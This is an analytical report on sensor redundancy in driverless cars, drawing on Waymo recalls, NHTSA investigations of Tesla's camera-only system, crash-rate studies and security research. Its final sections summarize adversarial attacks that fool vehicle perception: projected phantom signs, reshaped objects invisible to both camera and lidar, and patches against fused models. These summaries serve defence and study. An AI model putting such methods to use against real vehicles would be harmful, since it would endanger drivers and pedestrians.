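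Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day. It uses weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding is higher. This adds a source that does not depend on the car's judgement of the water, but it would not help with a burst water main on a dry day. On 6 May 2026 Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report.

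### Lanes closed for construction

The recall for construction zones involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. According to the filing, the cars did not recognize the signs, which is a failure to detect. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo says these cars failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both.

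A car that swerves through cones to avoid another vehicle has detected the cones but given them lower priority. The fault is in the arbitration rule, and better sensors would not correct it. But a second source could have helped with the Phoenix closures. The filing calls them "pre-planned", so somebody had a record of them before any car reached the ramp. A map that included planned closures would have contradicted the cars' reading of the road, as a stored stop sign contradicts a camera that misses it.

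The events also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next probably will too. Human drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same place so many times in a day. The fleet's shared software is a source of common-cause failure that redundancy inside each car cannot remove.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

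This was not enough, and there were eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the new recall notice that Waymo sent out another software update on 6 November, and that three days later three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

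California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

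A second recall filed the same day involves a failure between detecting a signal and responding to it. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A car needs to remember an officer's signal to stop, just as some of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested remembered a speed limit sign for a minute after it disappeared. Waymo had completed a software update for this fault by 6 November.

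The filings on the pole, the flood and the construction zones do not mention the validation layer. Waymo's descriptions of it are more recent than the pole collision, so it may not have existed in its present form in 2024. It did in 2026, and a check against traffic laws should block a path through a closed lane. Either the layer had no information that the lane was closed, as one would expect if it shares the Driver's perception, or it had that information and allowed the path because of the other hazard. The fix would be a separate source of information in the first case and a better rule in the second.

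### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Videos on social media showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software correctly treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car would occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm its decision before moving. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting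 for an answer added to the congestion.

A person looking at the scene from an office is in some ways an excellent cross-check, because human judgement and machine learning models fail on different occasions. But the cars all shared one queue for help. If staff can answer 100 requests an hour and normally receive 50, nobody waits long. If a power cut triples the requests to 150 an hour, the backlog grows by 50 every hour, and a car that asks for help two hours into the power cut will wait an hour for an answer. The check is then least available when the most cars need it, even though all the staff are doing their jobs properly.

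The fallback, in which a car stops while it waits for an answer, made this worse. One stopped car is fairly safe, but hundreds can block traffic across a city, including fire engines. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each one as a separate case.

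Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its main technical change was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this second source of data replaced some of the human confirmations, and unlike a remote operator, it can serve the whole fleet at once. A traffic light may appear dark because the power is out or because the camera cannot make out the lamp, and a report of a power cut in the area makes the first explanation much more likely.

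Six months later, Waymo's remedy for construction zones included more remote assistance. That may be reasonable because planned closures affect few cars at a time, but when seven cars enter the same construction zone in one day, their requests for help are not independent either. Waymo would need enough remote staff for the busiest hour, and it has not published how many it has or how long a car typically waits.

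### The crash record and what it can't separate

Waymo's overall safety record is very good despite these failures. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

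| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The figures count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human data come from police records. Because some crashes go unreported to the police, the comparison assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from those records and adds them back. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers. It excludes freeways for both groups and adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives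 most. Waymo admits that no perfect comparison exists.

The result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, after only 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The advantage varies by type of crash. In crashes between vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, a 96% reduction. In rear-end crashes it had 88, compared with 169 expected, a 48% reduction, and a Waymo car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

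Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, the American road safety institute, independently reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They took driverless car companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, such as scraping the underside of the car on a driveway. They then read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company ownership. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

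By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The method involves judgement, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case; otherwise, all three discussed it.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the IIHS results by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample. Waymo's own figures put the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco at 90%. The two studies cover different years and types of crash, and only Waymo adjusted for the districts where its cars drive, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the size of the advantage can depend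 on the comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to be injured, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how well the cars drive.

The studies do not show how much of Waymo's advantage comes from redundancy, because they compare the whole Waymo system with human drivers, and the two differ in far more than their sensors. Human drivers can be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Waymo also chooses where and in what weather its cars operate, and can correct a fault in every car within days. A car with only cameras and no map would have some of these advantages too. Waymo says its 200 million miles make it "clear" that cameras are not enough, but all those miles were in cars with lidar and radar. Without a comparison to camera-only cars, they cannot settle the dispute.

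The crash figures also leave out most of the failures in the recall filings. Both studies exclude freeways, where the cars drove into construction zones, and those incidents caused no collisions.

To isolate the effect of redundancy, Waymo would have to compare its system with versions in which one part is missing or degraded. It could replay recorded drives in simulation with the lidar data removed, the map deliberately out of date or the validation layer switched off, and count how many more collisions result. It could also publish how often the validation layer blocks a planned path during real driving, and how many of those paths would have ended in a crash. Comparing the fifth and sixth generations would be less informative, since Waymo changed the cameras, lidar, radar and software together.

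## What extra sensors cost, and Tesla's choice of cameras alone

Tesla made the opposite choice from Waymo and stopped fitting its cars with forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. It dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in North America in May 2021, and from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to the news site Teslarati. Some owners of older cars reported that technicians had unplugged the radar during a service visit. In October 2022 Tesla began to leave out the 12 ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*.

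Both times, Tesla removed the sensors before its camera software could fully replace them. Until May 2022, it limited automatic steering to 75 mph on cars without radar, according to Electrek (2022). At first, cars without ultrasonic sensors had no parking warnings and could not park themselves. The warnings returned about five months later, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Vision Park Assist Launches for Cars without Ultrasonic Sensors* (2023).

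### Tesla's reasons

Tesla argues that cameras and neural networks should be enough because roads are designed for people, who drive by sight. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" and said the sensors were expensive and unnecessary, as quoted by Mathews (2025) in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*. In 2021 he told investors that a "pure vision solution" could make a car "dramatically safer than the average person".

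In August 2025 Musk argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, according to Teslarati. He called this problem "sensor contention" and said it was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo later put its cars on freeways and has since withdrawn them, but its recall filing on construction zones describes missed closures and wrong priorities rather than disagreement between sensors.

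Musk overruled some Tesla engineers who wanted to keep radar, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. The Post interviewed nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, and reported that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla removed radar. The summary includes no counts, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

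Musk may have objected only to the radar available at the time. He later acknowledged in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar existed, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. Tesla developed a more precise radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars. The company dropped it because it added more noise than useful information, according to 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), a Chinese article labelled as written by AI.

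### Waymo's reply

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued against relying on cameras alone when he spoke to startup founders in August 2026, though he did not name Tesla. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, he accepted that people drive with just their eyes, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or assisting a driver. But Waymo wants to be much safer than people, and he said that for this goal, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

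Dolgov argues that each step in reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, takes roughly ten times as much work as the one before. A camera-only system may improve quickly at first and look good in a demonstration, then stop improving before it is safe enough to drive without a person.

He illustrated this with recordings from Waymo's cars. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing, while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Other recordings showed people climbing over a concrete barrier at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. A year earlier, Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, had shown similar videos, including one of a woman about to step out from behind a stopped bus.

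These examples show that lidar sometimes detects people whom a camera misses, but not how often this happens or where a camera-only system would stop improving. Waymo also chose which videos to show. The independent reviews by Viktor and by Wei and colleagues support part of the argument, because radar can compensate for cameras in fog, but they do not establish how safe a camera-only car can become.

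### Which sensor wins

The answer to Musk's question depends on the conditions. Suppose a car drives 10 million stretches of motorway, and 1,000 of them have a stationary vehicle in the car's lane. The radar detects 990 of these vehicles and also reports about 10,000 ghost targets.

In clear light, the camera misses only one vehicle in 1,000, so when the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the obstacle is almost always a ghost. About one such conflict in 10,000 involves a real vehicle. In low sun, the camera might miss half the vehicles, and about 495 of roughly 10,500 conflicts, or 4.7%, would then involve a real vehicle.

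If hitting a stationary vehicle does 100 times as much harm as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the chance of a real vehicle is above about 1%. So when only the radar detects a vehicle, the car should ignore the radar in clear light and brake in low sun. Always trusting the radar would cause thousands of needless stops, and the radar would be useless if the car always trusted the camera. Removing the radar eliminates its false detections, along with its warnings about those 495 real vehicles.

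Disagreement between sensors can also reveal that one has stopped working properly. If the radar is tracking four moving cars ahead and the camera detects none of them, the camera probably cannot see. The car can then slow down and warn the driver, even before it identifies what is ahead. Without a second kind of sensor, it has to detect from the camera's images alone that they are no longer good enough.

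Waymo mostly leaves this weighing to its trained model. According to Dolgov, each kind of sensor has its own encoder, which converts raw data into a form the main model can use. The model can then learn to give the camera less weight in glare. But combining the sensors' data can hide a failing sensor, so comparing the sensors separately is still useful.

### More cameras or more kinds of sensor

Tesla's cars also have redundancy, in the form of multiple cameras. Its robotaxi, the Cybercab, has eight, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. In *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a notice about a recall involving the door-pillar cameras, Tesla argues that the cameras' views overlap enough for safe lane changes even if a pillar camera is blocked. This overlap is a sensible precaution against a broken or dirty camera, but low sun or fog can affect several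 cameras at once.

| Cause of the problem | Would another camera help? | Would radar or lidar help? |
|---|---|---|
| One camera breaks or gets dirty | Yes, if the views overlap | Yes, for detecting obstacles |
| Low sun ahead | Rarely, because it faces the same sun | Yes |
| Thick fog | No | Radar would, lidar much less |
| Stickers on a stop sign | No | Hardly, since lidar detects only the shape of the plate |

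In glare, two forward cameras' failures have a correlation close to 1, so adding the second camera barely reduces the chance of missing the car ahead.

Waymo has reduced its own redundancy in a way that fits this difference, perhaps deliberately. Its sixth-generation system has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, but it still combines cameras, lidar and radar. Losing one camera probably leaves a larger gap in the camera view than before, but lidar and radar can still detect obstacles there. Dolgov described a car that caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Those sensors served as backups on that trip. Dolgov also said that the different sensors are "not backups to each other", which fits normal driving, when they all contribute to one view.

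### What an extra sensor costs

The price of extra sensors matters much more to a company that sells millions of cars than to one that runs a few thousand taxis. About 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have the company's supervised self-driving system. Adding a $1,000 sensor to each would cost $3.2 billion, while adding one to each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's latest recall would cost about $4.5 million. A robotaxi is also driven more miles than a privately owned car, and its fares help pay for the equipment.

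Prices have fallen since Musk called lidar expensive. Dolgov said that each of Waymo's six generations of hardware had cut the cost drastically, and warned against planning around today's price. Electrek had heard that a complete Waymo car, including its sensors and computer, cost close to $60,000. The $60,000 figure is hearsay, not a published price. Electrek put the saving from a simpler car at about $20,000, which comes to 8 cents a mile over a working life of 250,000 miles.

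In China, the price of a lidar for an ordinary car has fallen to roughly 1,000 yuan, or about $140, according to 试驾备忘录. Cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan now have one. At these prices, cost is a weak reason for leaving lidar out of a new car, though the cheap units may not be as good as those on a robotaxi. Most of the large Chinese carmakers combine several kinds of sensor and treat lidar as a safety backup. Uber's chief executive said all of its self-driving partners also combine cameras, radar and lidar, but that he "could be proven wrong" about this being the right solution.

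Besides their purchase price, extra sensors add to the cost of driving because they and the computers that process their data use electricity. They use more of it per mile in slow traffic. If the extra equipment draws 500 watts and the car otherwise uses 300 watt-hours per mile, the equipment adds 33 watt-hours per mile, or 11%, at a city average of 15 mph, but less than 3% at 60 mph.

Engineers also have to align the sensors with one another. If a radar points one degree away from the direction the software assumes, it misplaces a car 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres, roughly half the width of a lane. The radar and camera then disagree even though both are working. Engineers have to align multiple cameras too, so Tesla has reduced this work but not eliminated it.

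Timing differences between sensors can cause similar conflicts. If a lidar completes ten scans a second, a car travelling at 65 mph moves almost 3 metres between scans, and an oncoming car at the same speed gets nearly 6 metres closer. Software can wait for the slowest sensor, which delays its response, or estimate where everything has moved, which adds computing work and another source of error. Some of Musk's "contention" comes from these timing differences, and better synchronization can reduce it without removing a sensor.

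Every sensor needs cleaning and occasionally breaks. If each fails once in ten years on average, a car with 40 sensors needs about four sensor repairs a year, and one with 20 needs about two. Across a fleet of 4,500 cars, the difference is roughly 25 repairs a day. Using fewer cameras therefore saves Waymo money even if the cameras are cheap.

### Needless braking after the radar had gone

Complaints about needless braking in Teslas increased after the company removed the radar, even though radar ghosts can cause such braking. NHTSA received no more than five complaints a month between April and September 2021, then 13 in October and 51 in November, according to The Drive. The number fell to 32 in December and 24 in January.

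NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers typically reported that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead of them. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 incidents, about one for every 27 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

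The complaints jumped about five months after Tesla began to leave out the radar, but the timing is not conclusive. NHTSA notes that the jump also followed a recall, its own announcement of the investigation and media coverage. Publicity leads more owners to complain, even if their cars brake no more often than before.

Tesla changed the braking software in February and March 2022, and complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, without ruling out a defect. Removing radar evidently did not stop needless braking, since a camera model can also produce false alarms, for example from shadows. But Tesla reduced the complaints without bringing radar back.

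Reducing needless braking can make a car miss more obstacles. Complaints would not reveal this, because drivers do not report obstacles the car failed to detect unless something happens. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla to list the changes it had made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and to describe any effect on missed obstacles.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised self-driving system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in which the system was on and visibility was poor. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have the system.

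The suspected defect is that the system does not detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, or does not warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

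Tesla began to develop an update to this warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this or which cars had it.

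A car with only cameras can drive safely in fog if it estimates how far it can see and slows down accordingly. Suppose it can see 40 metres ahead, takes half a second to respond, and slows by 4 metres per second each second when braking on a wet road. It can then stop within that distance from 36 mph. Tesla's version 15 software, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed in bad weather. But slowing down works only if the software detects that the cameras cannot see, and in these crashes it apparently did not. A radar could have helped both by detecting the vehicle ahead and by contradicting a camera that reported an empty road.

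The driver is supposed to provide that second check, but may not realize that the system's vision has degraded without a warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes, and whether public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" imply more capability than the system has.

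NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the letter that contains these questions, also refers to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the related messages, reports and test records. The title suggests that radar helped, but the document might describe a broad failure of cameras or just a few scenes in which radar did better. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for eight answers, including the one on this document, to 23 September 2026. The investigation was still under way in early December.

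Nine crashes do not give a crash rate without the number of miles Tesla's cars drove with the system on, which NHTSA has asked the company to provide. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Public records are often even less informative. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on three more deaths, with redactions that limit what outsiders can learn about them.

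### Too few driverless miles to compare

Tesla's robotaxis have too few confirmed miles without a human driver or monitor for a good comparison with Waymo's, although both companies carry passengers in Austin. About a year after launching the service in June 2025, Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 such miles. Waymo's total by then was roughly 700 times as high.

At the human rates in Waymo's safety comparison, average drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles. At Waymo's rate, there would be about 0.25. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, Tesla would prove little, because average drivers would also have none about one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

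Electrek puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat, but does not explain which crashes it counted. It may have compared every incident that Tesla must disclose with only those human crashes that appear in police records. If so, counting only the 22% of incidents that the IIHS researchers thought people might report to the police would lower Tesla's rate to about two-thirds of the human rate. On the other hand, the monitors may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused, so without them the rate might have been higher.

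More evidence should come soon. Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By October, the agency estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis. NHTSA was also considering a petition, based on three videos, alleging that they sped in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). Radar and lidar would hardly help prevent such speeding, since the car has to get the speed limit from a sign or a map.

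Even with equal mileage, the companies' crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo operates only in selected districts, while privately owned Teslas drive almost anywhere, with a driver who can intervene. The two companies also use different software and training data. Thirumalai himself said in 2025 that one could not statistically compare Waymo's system with another, because the companies lacked comparable safety measures. Waymo's better record therefore does not prove Dolgov's argument about cameras, though he may well be right.

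Researchers can run a controlled comparison on public datasets that include camera, lidar and radar recordings by counting how many more objects a system misses when it has only the camera data. But a dataset recorded mostly in clear weather understates the value of radar, and a higher detection score does not translate directly into fewer crashes. A camera model trained on a small public dataset may also be much weaker than Tesla's.

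Tesla is better placed to run this test, because its older cars recorded radar and camera data together on ordinary roads. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before or after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. If Tesla made such comparisons, they could show how many obstacles the radar detected that the cameras missed, and how many it reported that weren't there. Tesla can ask the agency to keep the results confidential.

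## Projected images and attacks on several sensors at once

An extra sensor cannot prevent needless braking if the software brakes for anything the camera detects. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car had forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which can detect a projected image, but it still braked, slowing to 14 mph.

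The team calls such an image a phantom, and it can be very brief. In another test, the researchers hid a stop sign in an advertisement and played the advertisement on a television in the middle of a closed road to simulate a digital billboard. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped for the sign. The team's accounts differ on whether the sign was on screen for 125 or 500 milliseconds. In a separate test with a projector, the car detected every phantom sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. A driver could easily miss such a flash, and it leaves no sticker behind for investigators to find. Three of the four cars tested by Wang and colleagues remembered signs, and a car that does so might keep acting on a phantom after it disappears.

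Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and treated an object as real even when only the camera detected it. Under this "either" rule, an appearing attack has to fool only one source. The rule is reasonable for pedestrians because people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do and ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, so a missing echo is weak evidence that the road is empty. A car that braked only when radar confirmed the camera's report would have ignored some real people as well as the phantom.

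### Four small networks that judge a sign

The team's countermeasure, GhostBusters, analyzes the camera images themselves. When the car's software detects a road sign, four small neural networks each examine a different aspect of it.

| Network | What it receives | What can give a phantom away |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The brightness of each part of the sign | A projected sign gives off more light than a painted one |
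| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves show through the picture |
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign cut out | The place is an unlikely one for a sign |
| Depth | The apparent movement of each part of the scene between frames | The sign moves exactly as the wall behind it does |

Each of the four networks passes on an embedding from one of its inner layers instead of a vote. The embedding holds more detail than a label of "real" or "fake". A fifth network, the combiner, joins the four embeddings and produces a single verdict. At least one of the four networks disagreed with the others in 90% of the images, so a rule that required unanimity would have been almost useless. The combiner can learn from examples which kinds of disagreement matter.

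On test images, the committee caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single larger network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, missing about four times as many. No three of the networks did as well as all four, which suggests that each contributed something the others lacked. The researchers also added the committee to seven existing sign detectors. Phantoms had fooled these detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time, and with the committee the average fell below 1%. The committee took 1.2 milliseconds to check a sign.

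Nassi and colleagues then attacked the committee with eight methods for making adversarial examples, each with full access to the networks. The committee remained more accurate than any of its members alone, by a margin of more than 50% on average. An attacker with a projector can change the picture but not the wall, the street lighting or the car's headlights. Choosing a smooth wall to get past the surface network may put the sign in a place that the context network classifies as unusual for a sign.

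The committee rejected no real signs in the test, but it could still reject some on the road. The test set had 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passed 100 signs a day would discard a real one about every 17 days. The images also came from night drives past phantoms on nine surfaces. A digital billboard is smooth, bright and visible by day, so it may be harder to recognize as a fake. The committee checks only road signs, so it would not have stopped the car from braking for the projected pedestrian. All four networks also depend on the same camera.

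### One object that misleads camera and lidar

Lidar would have contradicted the projected pedestrian, and it can also detect the shape of an object whose colours confuse a camera. Many engineers therefore regarded combining a camera with lidar as a general defence against attacks on either one. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this by looking for a single object that would mislead both.

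A sticker changes an object's appearance but hardly its shape, so it has little effect on lidar. Shape affects both lidar and cameras, because it determines where laser pulses reflect and how light and shadow fall in the camera image. The researchers started with a 3D computer model of an ordinary traffic cone, bench or toy car, and used an optimization program to reshape its surface until neither sensor's detection model detected it. They had full access to the detection models, which came from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. For the most successful designs, the program moved points on the surface by about three centimetres on average.

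The team digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance from 25 mph. The software had detected the ordinary versions in every scene. It missed the altered cones and benches in all 100 scenes, and the altered toy cars in 91 to 97, depending on which camera and lidar models the researchers combined. They counted an attack as successful only when both models missed the object. In those cases, no arbitration rule could have recovered the object from the models' outputs, because even the "either" rule needs at least one source to detect it.

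Random dents of a similar size made both models miss the cone in only 8% of scenes. Ordinary wear would therefore rarely defeat both sensors, but an attacker can search for the few shapes that do. The two sensors rely on different physics, but they measure the same object, so an attacker who controls its shape can affect both. For this reason, multiplying the sensors' separate failure rates from normal driving doesn't predict the result of an attack.

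The researchers also tried printed objects and a complete driving system in simulation.

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar on a real vehicle, with a 75 cm cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Camera and lidar over a miniature road, with a small cone | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Apollo in a driving simulator, with a cone | Stopped in all 100 runs | Hit the cone in all 100 runs |

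None of these tests used a complete car on a road. The team lost access to its test vehicle before adding a camera, and the miniature cone stood at a distance equivalent to only about three metres. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) found that lidar results can carry over from simulation to the real world, which makes the simulated crashes somewhat more credible. An object designed for one combination of models also fooled another combination about 75% of the time, although some of the combinations shared a camera or lidar model.

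The defences that Cao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66%, and retraining one camera model with altered objects reduced it to 69%. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, but warn that an object's shape also affects radar echoes.

The lidar measured the cone, but its model failed to classify the measurements as an obstacle. A simpler, separate rule that makes the car brake for any solid shape above the road surface might be more effective, because it would not need to recognize a cone. However, the car would also brake for some harmless things, such as a plastic bag.

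### A fused model that relies too much on its camera

Apollo and Autoware.AI ran separate camera and lidar models and combined the results with written rules. Many newer systems merge the two kinds of data inside one model. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six such models through the camera alone.

The researchers tested printed patches on six models in two ways. A patch on the road in front of the car was meant to hide everything nearby, but it worked on only two models and left the other four almost unaffected. In the worse case, the model's accuracy at finding objects fell from 0.824 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch on a particular vehicle worked on all six models. It lowered the average confidence that the vehicle was there from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 threshold for accepting a detection, and hardly changed the detection of other objects.

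Lidar made surprisingly little difference. The same kind of patch reduced confidence by 90% in a camera-only model and by an average of 79% in the models that also had correct lidar data. Yet most of these models' accuracy normally comes from lidar. On a standard test, the model that suffered most from the road patch scored 0.679 with both sensors and 0.649 in a lidar-only version, so leaving out the camera would have reduced its accuracy by only about 4% in normal conditions.

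Cheng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. A fusion model turns each sensor's data into numbers called features, then combines them with weights it has learned. If a₁ and a₂ are camera features and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are lidar features, each fused feature is

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃.

If a patch changes a₁ by Δ, the fused feature changes by wᵢ₁Δ, even though every lidar feature is still correct. Later layers receive only the altered fused feature.

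An attack on the camera can have a large effect even when the model gives the camera a small weight. Suppose a model scores an object as 0.2 × camera + 0.8 × lidar and reports it if the total exceeds 0.5. When both features are 1, the total is 1. A patch that pushes the camera feature to −2, far outside its usual range, lowers the total to 0.4, and the model no longer reports the object. If the designer limited each feature to between 0 and 1, the patch could not lower the total below 0.8. Real models are much more complicated, but they learn their weights mainly from ordinary drives, in which the camera is rarely so misleading. Training therefore teaches a model to use the camera when this helps on average, but not how far to rely on it during an attack.

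The model's design also matters. The two models that the road patch affected processed images with a transformer network, which relates distant parts of a picture to one another. The other four used networks that work mainly on small neighbouring areas. When the researchers retrained one of the vulnerable models with the second kind of network, its sensitivity became more concentrated on the objects themselves. This makes a patch on the road less effective but does not protect an object that carries a patch.

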